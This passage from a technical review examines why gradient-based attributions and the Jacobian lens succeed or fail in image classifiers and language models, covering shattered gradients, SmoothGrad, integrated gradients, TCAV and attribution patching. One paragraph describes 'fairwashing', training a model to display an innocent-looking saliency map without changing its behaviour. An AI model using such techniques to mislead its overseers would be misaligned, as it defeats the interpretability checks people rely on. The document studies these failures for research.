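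For the L/ℓ model, the same calculation gives a correlation of about √(ℓ/L) from layer ℓ to the output. In a 40-layer model, this is 0.95 from layer 36, 0.71 from layer 20 and 0.33 from layer 4. A direction pulled back to layer 36 in one text should therefore be nearly right for another, but one pulled back to layer 4 would typically be about 71 degrees off.

These rates are for inputs with unrelated on-off patterns, but nearby inputs share more active units. If the vectors entering a layer are θ degrees apart, a layer with random weights multiplies the gradient correlation by 1 − θ/180, which is 1/2 at 90 degrees and 0.97 at 5 degrees. If the angle stayed at 5 degrees through 24 plain layers, the correlation would be about 0.5. Plain ReLU layers without normalisation also make inputs more alike. Balduzzi and colleagues found that by layer 50 of these networks most units were either always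 on or always off, so halving the correlation at each layer overstates the decay. With batch normalisation, the share of units on for both inputs stayed at a quarter.

The rates also hold only at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on training as an open problem, but they found that preventing it at the start helps. They paired the weights so that each network began as an exactly linear function, whose gradients cannot shatter. Networks of about 200 layers without skip connections learned to classify small photographs about as well as residual networks.

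### Shattering with perfect conditioning

The earlier map (x² − y², 2xy) has a condition number of 1, yet its pulled-back directions vary between inputs. A deep network's gradients can also shatter while its Jacobian is perfectly conditioned. Suppose a network uses the absolute value instead of ReLU, so that each unit's slope is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and every weight matrix is a rotation. Each layer's Jacobian is then orthogonal, so all singular values of the end-to-end Jacobian are 1 at almost every input and at any depth. But if two inputs produce pre-activations with unrelated signs, their slopes are opposite in about half the units. The agreeing and disagreeing terms cancel on average, so a single layer can make the gradients uncorrelated.

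To detect shattering, a researcher has to compare pulled-back directions at several inputs.

### How a tiny change can rewrite a saliency map

Early evidence that this divergence affects explanations came from image classifiers. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tracked the derivative for one pixel while gradually adding random noise too faint for a person to see. The classifier labelled every version correctly, but the derivative changed a lot, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

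Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, randomly raised or lowered each colour value in 512 ImageNet photographs by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method. The measure is strict, however, and they note that random changes left the overall shape of the importance maps largely intact. Changes designed to alter the maps disrupted them much more, without changing the predicted label.

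To first order, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the Hessian. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with the score g(w · x), a single nonlinear unit. If δ changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction changes the gradient most, the relative change in the gradient grows with the number of pixels. If the weights are evenly spread and w has a fixed length, it grows as the square root of that number, about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. But in this example every pixel's importance changes by the same proportion, so a normalised importance map would look the same. The map changes only if the network has several units with different weights and δ alters the balance between them.

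Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an image can be altered to produce a saliency map chosen in advance. They changed a picture of a dog almost imperceptibly so that its saliency map matched that of a cat. They repeated this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods on VGG-16, an image classifier without skip connections. The predicted class never changed, and the typical change in the output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other architectures, including ResNet-18, which has skip connections.

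Their explanation is geometric. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the score is constant, so it turns as the input moves along a bend in that surface. For example, if the surface is a circle of radius 0.1, moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by one radian, or about 57 degrees. On a circle of radius 10, the same step turns it by about half a degree. The normalised gradient changes by at most the largest curvature along the path times the distance travelled on the surface. In ReLU networks, the surface is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

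Ghorbani and colleagues stress that both saliency maps are correct, since each gives the network's true sensitivity at its input, and that the fragility is a property of the network. A stable map can also be misleading. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves nearly the same result for saliency maps as Mackey and colleagues prove for the Jacobian lens. Someone could train a model to show an innocent-looking map, without changing its behaviour on real data, by altering its derivatives in directions in which real data never vary.

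### Current vision and language models

Image classifiers still have this problem, although its severity depends heavily on architecture and training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained models from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then searched for the small input change that turned the gradient most while keeping the output nearly constant. The average score was 0.61 for ResNet-50, a turn of at least 36 degrees, and 0.11, or about 6 degrees, for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 has both skip connections and batch normalisation, so these do not guarantee stable gradients. The transformer used ReLU, so smooth activation functions cannot explain its more stable gradients.

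Raising the learning rate, which favours solutions with lower curvature, reduced the scores to 0.10 and 0.07 and improved accuracy in both models. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function after training reduced ResNet-50's score to zero, meaning its maps were perfectly stable, but only because the model no longer worked. Its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which is chance for ten classes.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000 Imagenette photographs. Plain gradients scored 1.12 on a measure of how much small input changes alter the resulting map, compared with 0.16 for the paper's smoothed alternative.

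Robust predictions do not guarantee robust saliency maps, as *eXIAA* (2025) reports for ImageNet. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) tested adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The saliency maps became sharper but sometimes less stable, and smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restored stability.

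Explanations other than gradients can also have this weakness. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) redirected the heatmaps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without changing its predictions. Those heatmaps compare image patches with text and involve no gradients.

The evidence for language models is less direct. Liu and colleagues note that plain gradient maps are often noisy. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients more reliable than the other gradient methods it tried on language and vision-language models. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds limited noise to each token's embedding and measures how well the output withstands it. This method was more faithful than gradient-based methods across six language models and three tasks. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of shattering, because plain gradients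 can also do badly when a score saturates.

It is therefore unclear how closely trained language models follow the rates in the table. Their decay may be slower, since nearly half the layers in Muhtar and colleagues' 32-layer model were close to linear, and the Jacobians of such layers should barely vary between inputs.

### Averaging over noise

Smilkov and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, SmoothGrad. It adds Gaussian noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that with enough samples this average is the exact gradient of a different function,

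f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

where ε is noise with standard deviation σ. The new function replaces the model's score at each input with its average over the surrounding neighbourhood.

Suppose the score is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope swing between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise in x with σ = 0.003 shrinks the sine term's contribution by a factor of about 90, which keeps the slope between 0.89 and 1.11.

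This result assumes unlimited samples. With n samples, the typical error of the estimate falls as 1/√n. In this example, 50 samples leave an error of about 1, as large as the underlying slope, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 5,000. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples, but they judged by eye. Fifty may be too few for a concept readout, which needs an accurate direction.

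A concept direction needs the signed average of the gradients. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer ImageNet maps by taking absolute values, and many descriptions of SmoothGrad average the absolute gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model. In the ripple example, the average absolute slope is about 6.4, which mostly measures the strength of the ripple.

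*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient but adds to it a series of higher derivatives weighted by the noise level. For a smooth function, the two descriptions are equivalent, because the plain gradient plus that series is the Taylor expansion of the smoothed gradient. The expansion fails for a ReLU network, where the higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the gradient changes at the kinks, but averaging still works for these networks.

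Gradients can sometimes be smoothed without sampling. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation only when computing the explanation, which takes one forward and one backward pass. They proved that, for a single unit, this is equivalent to averaging the gradient over a particular kind of noise, and they found that the two methods produce similar maps in deeper networks. Both methods made the explanations substantially harder to manipulate. Satkiewicz and colleagues replace each ReLU's on-off switch in the backward pass with the approximate probability that the unit would be on for nearby inputs. This approximates the local average gradient only if the units switch independently.

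### Choosing the noise level

With too little noise, f_σ is almost the same as f, so its gradient is still erratic however many samples are averaged, and with too much, the average describes inputs unlike the original. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. Even 10 per cent moves an image about three times as far as the random changes Ghorbani and colleagues used, so the result describes a fairly wide neighbourhood. The Jacobian lens averages over different texts, which covers a much wider one.

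Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, connect the choice of noise level to shattering. In their view, the noisy copies should be far enough from the original input to reach many linear pieces of the network, but close enough for a linear approximation to hold. Their method, SmoothTaylor, multiplies the gradient at each noisy copy by the difference between the original input and the copy, then averages the results. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, it gave less noisy maps than integrated gradients and located influential regions better, especially with noise tuned for each image.

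SmoothTaylor is nevertheless a poor choice for finding a concept direction. With Gaussian noise, integration by parts shows that each pixel's score tends to −σ² times the second derivative of f_σ with respect to that pixel as the number of samples grows. The score therefore measures curvature instead of slope, and in a linear model it would be zero for every pixel.

Smoothing removes the erratic part of the gradient, but also any real dependence on details finer than the noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which still uses SmoothGrad with about 50 samples, says it is uncertain whether the discarded noise encodes real features of the model. The answer depends partly on how the gradient will be used. The plain gradient is right for predicting the effect of a vanishingly small edit, but for a larger edit, an average over a neighbourhood about as wide as the edit should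 do better. Results from Satkiewicz and colleagues fit this. On a test comparing each map's predictions with the effects of large input changes, their smoothed version had an error score of 65, against 598 for the plain gradient.

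## Which documented failures of gradient attribution can Jacobian spectra explain?

Researchers have documented other failures of gradient attribution besides unstable saliency maps. Uneven singular values are enough to explain a failure if it can occur in a linear network, where the Jacobian is the same at every input, and disappears when all the singular values are equal. A failure that occurs only in nonlinear networks must have another cause, such as curvature or variation between inputs.

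### Maps that ignore the later layers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also trained networks to memorise more than 95 per cent of a set of shuffled labels, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

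Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did those of GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative entries of the gradient to zero at every ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input looked much the same after randomisation, but the signs of their entries changed, and their signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the outline of a bird in the image stays visible whatever the gradient is.

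In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same insensitivity in more methods, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods pass relevance backwards through the network using their own rules instead of the chain rule. One common rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 75, 25 and 0 per cent of the relevance. Each layer then acts as a matrix with no negative entries, and the saliency map comes from the product of these matrices.

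Such a product tends towards rank one. Let C be the product for the layers nearest the input. Multiplying it by the next layer's matrix replaces each column of C with a weighted sum of C's columns. None of the weights is negative, so the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span. Under mild conditions, which exclude zero columns and columns at right angles, each further layer narrows the cone until every column points in a single direction c. The product is then cγᵀ for some vector γ, and any vector v arriving from the later layers becomes

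cγᵀv = (γ · v) c

The later layers can change only the size and sign of the map, even though they decide between "cat" and "dog".

The signs of the entries in a residual layer's correction can determine whether the Jacobian's columns align as depth increases. If the correction has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), adding the identity gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose columns are 37 degrees apart. The product of two such layers has columns 13 degrees apart, and with four layers the angle is 1.4 degrees and the condition number is 81. Changing one sign in the correction can instead give a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2). This matrix is a rotation multiplied by √5, so the product's columns stay at right angles at any depth. A skip connection therefore does not prevent the columns from aligning if the corrections have no negative entries.

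In random-matrix theory, no single direction dominates a product of wide, zero-mean Gaussian matrices at any realistic depth. But setting the negative entries of one such matrix of width 4,096 to zero makes its largest singular value about 22 times the second largest, because its entries then have a positive mean.

Sixt and colleagues measured the collapse by sending two random vectors back from the final layer and computing the cosine similarity of the results. They used 200 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For nearly all the modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99, and the maps for a random class and the correct class were almost identical. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that equals gradient × input in simple ReLU networks. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed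 this interaction, DeepLIFT collapsed too, as the theory predicts.

Uneven singular values explain this failure, but they are those of the modified matrices, not of the network's own Jacobian. The plain gradient did not collapse in these classifiers. Trained language models may fall between these two cases, because random directions pulled back to the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B should already be fairly similar. The random-vector test needs only two backward passes, so it would be an easy check on any gradient readout. It would also be useful for relevance patching, which applies LRP's rules to language models, because some LRP rules that allow negative entries also collapsed.

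The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, the most prominent failure in the original tests, because the method's extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so no fixed matrix describes it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) covers it with a theory based on how attributions align with the input. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical when early layers were randomised, though they reproduced the method's insensitivity to the last layer.

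The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. With one object per image, a map can highlight the right place without using the later layers. Results are more consistent for methods that do not modify the gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods of this kind it tested on images were sensitive to the weights.

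### Saturation and integrated gradients

Saturation makes a derivative underestimate the effect of a large change, as in the earlier example of removing a concept. If the score is 1 − exp(−5x), where x is the concept's strength, it rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034.

Curvature causes the saturation failure in a function of one variable. Uneven singular values cannot cause it, because such a function has only one singular value and thus a condition number of 1 at every input. In a network with more dimensions, saturation can also make the singular values uneven. At x = 1, the map from (x, y) to (1 − exp(−5x), y) has singular values of 0.034 and 1, a condition number of about 30. The linear map from (x, y) to (0.034x, y) has the same Jacobian there. Changing x from 1 to 0 changes the first output by 0.993 in the saturated map and by 0.034 in the linear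 one. We therefore can't tell from a small singular value at one input whether a direction is unimportant or saturated.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to fix this. They argued that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive some credit. Plain gradients break this rule wherever the function is flat. Integrated gradients give feature i the score

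(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x)

where F is the network's score, x the input and x′ the baseline. The scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example, the slope falls from 5 at x = 0 to 0.034 at x = 1 and averages 0.993, which is the correct total. Averaging it at only five evenly spaced points already gives 0.953. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

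The concept's score now depends on the baseline. Moving the baseline from 0 to 0.5 reduces the score from 0.993 to 0.075 with the same network and input. With two features, the baseline can also affect which one gets the credit. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. A baseline of (1, 0) gives x₂ all the credit because only x₂ changes. Each attribution is correct relative to its own baseline.

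Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for vision models and a zero embedding for text. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the image scores zero, even if the object is black. Sarpong and Commey list other choices, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. They treat the baseline as a modelling assumption that researchers should report. The choice is harder for an activation in the middle of a language model, because it is less clear what the absence of a concept looks like there.

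### Concept vectors that change between layers

TCAV multiplies a concept vector learned from examples by a gradient computed through the rest of the network, and either can be wrong. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that TCAV results can contradict each other between layers. In a network trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, one layer's score indicated that crosses made the class "solid red squares" more likely, and the next layer's score indicated the opposite. Linear classifiers detected the shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy in every layer, so the information was present throughout.

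Such contradictions occur in a minority of cases. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0 (evenly split on the direction of a concept's effect) to 1 (all agree). The average was 0.84 for the synthetic pictures and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But 23 and 14 per cent of the scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

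Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors consistent if adding v₁ at the earlier layer has the same effect as adding v₂ at the later one, for every input:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

where a is the earlier activation and f is the computation between the two layers. They proved that this is possible only if f is linear, apart from a part that repeats with period v₁. A linear f satisfies it at any condition number, by setting v₂ to the Jacobian times v₁. Exact consistency therefore fails because the Jacobian varies between inputs.

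Poor conditioning can produce contradictory scores even in a linear network. Suppose the later layer receives (10x, y) from the earlier layer's (x, y), and the concept is present when the sum of the later layer's two numbers is large enough. The concept vector is then (1, 1) at the later layer and (10, 1) at the earlier layer, where the same boundary depends on 10x + y. If the output's gradient at the later layer is (−1, 2), the directional derivative there is −1 + 2 = 1. The gradient at the earlier layer is (−10, 2), so the derivative there is −100 + 2 = −98. The TCAV score is therefore 1 at the later layer and 0 at the earlier one, although both concept classifiers are perfect and both gradients are exact. The scores would have agreed if the later layer had received x and y unchanged.

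A layer's Jacobian maps a change in activation forward, while its transpose maps the perpendicular to a classifier's boundary backward. The two directions agree for every concept only if the layer stretches all directions equally.

An experiment by Nicolson and colleagues helps to separate the causes of inconsistency between layers. For "striped" in ResNet-50, they compared ordinary concept vectors at neighbouring layers with a vector at the later layer optimised directly for consistency. The optimised vector had a smaller error, so part of the inconsistency comes from how classifiers define concept vectors, and conditioning could affect this part. Some error remained after optimisation, which indicates that the Jacobian's variation also contributes.

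He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the disagreement in *GCAV* by combining the concept vectors of all layers into one vector and translating it back into each layer. They trained the combination partly to minimise the variance of TCAV scores across layers, so lower variance is not independent evidence that the scores became more faithful. The method could also hide real differences in how a network responds to a concept at different depths.

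### Concept vectors that change between training runs

Repeated runs at a single layer can also give different results, because each run compares the concept examples with a different random sample. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under some technical assumptions, the variance of the concept vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and vision-language models were consistent with this. The network and its gradients stayed fixed, so all of the variation came from the concept vector.

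The variance of the directional derivative also falls as 1/N, but that of the TCAV score often doesn't. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so even a tiny error in the vector can flip the sign for an image whose derivative is close to zero. Averaging the score over s independent runs reduces its variance as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many random examples for a stable vector, but several moderately sized runs for a stable score.

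The Jacobian affects the TCAV score indirectly, through how similar the gradients are across pictures. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra pictures have derivatives near zero. If their gradients are nearly parallel, as one would expect when the later layers transmit very few directions, all 20 derivatives change sign together and the score jumps by 0.2. If their gradients are unrelated, as in a network with shattered gradients, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02.

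Even a perfectly stable vector may represent the wrong concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. Its TCAV scores suggested that red made the class "striped triangles" more likely, but the network correctly recognised all 2,374 test pictures of that class, so it probably did not rely on colour. The vector for red contained part of the vector for triangles. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists this as a general weakness of concept vectors and probes. The weakness comes from correlated concepts in the data, so a better-conditioned Jacobian would not remove it.

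### Attribution patching against real interventions

Attribution patching offers a more direct test, because researchers can carry out the intervention whose effect the gradient is supposed to predict. Kramár and colleagues did this in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one case they patched activations from a prompt about Beijing and China into one about Barcelona and Spain. They tested MLP neurons, the queries and keys that determine where each attention head attends, and the values and outputs that carry the information it moves.

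The main concern is important components that the gradient ranks too low. Intervening on a component that ranks too high soon reveals the mistake, but researchers are unlikely to check one near the bottom of the list. On the city prompts in Pythia-12B, many of the components that the gradient badly underrated were queries and keys.

This happens because the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, saturates. When only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score relative to the other positions. At s = 8 the weight is 0.9997 and its slope is about 0.0003. If patching moves s to −8, the weight falls by 0.999, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.005, too small by a factor of almost 190. As in the one-variable example, the error comes from curvature. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient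 only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

Conditioning does help to explain errors that arise from cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the skip connection and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. A direction that the later layers nearly cancel has a small singular value in the Jacobian, and the condition number limits how much a relative error can grow. The initial 10 per cent error comes from nonlinearity, and poor conditioning only amplifies it.

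Kramár and colleagues repair cancellation by computing the gradient once for each layer, each time blocking the routes through that layer's update, and then averaging the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1, which keeps the average from falling close to zero. The three most important neurons that this repair recovered had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. Cancellation against the direct route can account for the first two but not the third, which had no direct effect. The repair matters less when researchers average over many prompts, because near-cancellation tends to occur only for particular prompts.

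The combined method, AtP*, also includes a gradient-free check that patches random groups of the remaining components to set a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. This check is useful for a readout from a badly conditioned layer because it measures the error directly, whatever its cause.

### Limits that no spectrum would remove

Some limits on attribution hold for any network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Linear means that the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the weighted sum of their attributions. The paper proves that, for these methods and a sufficiently rich class of models, any behaviour near an input is compatible with any attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution can therefore do no better than random guessing about whether increasing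 a feature would raise or lower the score.

Two functions of one variable illustrate this:

f₁(x) = x + sin(2πx)/π and f₂(x) = x − sin(2πx)/π

f₁ and f₂ both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give x a score of 1 for both functions. But at x = 1 the slope of f₁ is 3 and the slope of f₂ is −1, so a small increase in x would raise f₁ and lower f₂. The condition number is 1 throughout, so poor conditioning cannot explain this failure.

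The plain gradient isn't complete, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. The gradient gives both slopes correctly but misses the total change in a saturated function. Integrated gradients give the total but not the slope, so the choice between the two methods depends on whether someone plans a small edit or wants to compare the input with a baseline.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and one training run produces a model that uses the first while another produces a model that uses the second. Any ranking that orders the two features the same way for both models must be wrong about at least one model. This conflict does not depend on the singular values of any single model's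 Jacobian.

Limits like these make some disagreement between methods unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to different assumptions about what a feature's absence means or which neighbourhood counts as local. Low agreement between two methods is therefore not enough to show that the gradient is badly conditioned.

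### Where plain gradients do well

Despite these failures, gradients through an entire language model can predict the effects of interventions well. Attribution patching found important components more efficiently than the other approximations Kramár and colleagues tried. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, where replacing an activation disrupts much more than one fact.

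The clearest results for input tokens come from Liu and colleagues' token-blanking test, described earlier. One version of their method, the plain gradient, pulls back the correct word's direction. Another, the Fisher Scope, pulls back the direction in the final vector that most affects the whole set of word probabilities. They tested both on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one for predicting the last word of a story and the other for translating from German. The table gives the drop in the correct word's log-probability, combined over the three shares of tokens they blanked out. Larger drops are better.

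| Model and task | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, last word | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last word | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

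The plain gradient beat integrated gradients in 7 of 12 comparisons, including those on three smaller models. The tokens it selected mattered three to six times as much as random ones. If saturation were the main problem in these models, integrated gradients should have won consistently. Blanking out a token is a large change to the input, so the gradient was useful for ranking tokens even well outside the small neighbourhood in which it is exact.

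These gradients cross every layer of the model, so the effective rank should be at its lowest. Low rank may explain why the Fisher Scope performs so well without being given the correct word. If the later layers transmit only a few directions, many different output directions will pull back to similar mixtures of them and rank the tokens in a similar order. Liu and colleagues give a simpler explanation: the tokens that most affect the whole set of probabilities are usually the ones that the likely words depend on. They also found that using up to 256 output directions instead of one improved the ranking only slightly. This small gain fits both explanations, because one direction may already dominate the word probabilities before any Jacobian is involved.

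## What does averaging the Jacobian over many inputs recover?

A saliency map requires computing a new gradient for each input, while the Jacobian lens uses one fixed matrix per layer, the mean of the Jacobians from many texts. How well the lens works depends on how similar those Jacobians are and on how unevenly each one stretches vectors in different directions.

### Building the lens

Gurnee and colleagues build their lens from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble a model's training data. The procedure has four steps:

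1. Run the model on a text and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate of the final residual stream and backpropagate from it at all positions at once. For each earlier activation, this gives the coordinate's total sensitivity at the activation's own position and every later one.
3. Average the result over source positions. This is one row of the text's matrix.
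4. Repeat for every coordinate to complete the matrix, then average the matrices of all the texts.

Averaging the Jacobian over 1,000 texts takes about 4 million backward passes for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, although each pass covers every layer. Reading an activation afterwards takes little compute, because it requires multiplying the activation by its layer's mean Jacobian, applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and ranking the words by score.

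The formula averages over later positions, whereas the published code sums over them. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the lens to study AI agents, follows the code. If all texts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, so they rank words identically. Most of the pairs link a position to a later one. In a 128-token text, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs link a position to itself.

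Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many inputs to cancel effects specific to one text and keep an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. For example, after "The opposite of hot is", a nudge towards "hot" should raise the score of "cold", which is an effect they want to cancel.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether lens vectors have the effects the readout implies by swapping them inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they removed the activation's component along the lens vector for "soccer" and added an equal component along the one for "rugby". The new item was always outside the model's ten most likely outputs before the swap, and it reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials afterwards.

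They then asked whether any other direction that encodes the concept would work equally well. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a non-negative combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They rescaled the two parts to the same size and swapped each one separately.

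A second test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the intermediate "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The concept vectors for this test came from prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways, and the split used 25 lens vectors.

| What they swapped | New item in the top five | New answer ranked first |
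|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming test is weaker evidence than the two-step questions, because a lens vector is by construction a direction that tends to raise a word's score. In the two-step questions, swapping the vectors for two intermediate words has to change the answer, which is a different word. The vector for "ant" might contain a little of "6", but then swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should work at the same depth. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network.

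The two-step test swaps the activation's coordinates along two lens vectors. If the vectors have equal length, the swap reverses the activation's component along their difference. A badly conditioned Jacobian can distort that difference before anything else, so the successful swaps are evidence that the averaged matrix keeps at least some contrasts between words accurate.

A concept can appear in the readout without affecting what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with that for "French". The model then reported the wrong language and named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so it was impossible to tell from the readout alone which tasks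 depended on it.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested swaps independently on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, by editing one token at one layer. Copying the token's whole activation from a prompt that names the new item gives an upper limit on what such an edit can do.

| Task | Jacobian lens | Logit lens, same layer | Copying the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 73% | 2% | 99% |
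| Company behind a product | 45% | 16% | 95% |
| Antonym | 0% | – | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | – | 88% |

Copying the activation worked for antonyms and translations, so it contained the necessary information, which the lens vectors did not capture. Lens vectors are therefore faithful for some kinds of concept and nearly useless for others in the same model.

Zahedi and colleagues also tried to make the model give a particular answer by adding a word's direction to the activation at the last token. The logit lens direction succeeded for at least 90 per cent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, but the Jacobian lens direction reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30 onwards. One likely reason is that most pairs of positions in the average link a position to a later one, and the last token has no later ones. The added vector was also as long as the activation itself, far beyond the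 range in which a derivative is accurate.

### How much the recipe matters

Gurnee and colleagues varied almost every step of the construction:

- Stopping one layer before the end gave slightly better readouts than using the final layer. The last block seems to specialise in adjusting next-token probabilities, and including it sometimes added noise. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 therefore omits it.
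- Holding attention patterns fixed during backpropagation left the readouts much the same, and sometimes increased the effect of removing a lens vector.
- Some individual Jacobians are far larger than the rest and could dominate a mean, but replacing the mean with the median changed little.
- Leaving out early tokens, or tokens followed by punctuation, brought no meaningful improvement.
- Ten texts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. Going up to 1,000 brought modest further gains.

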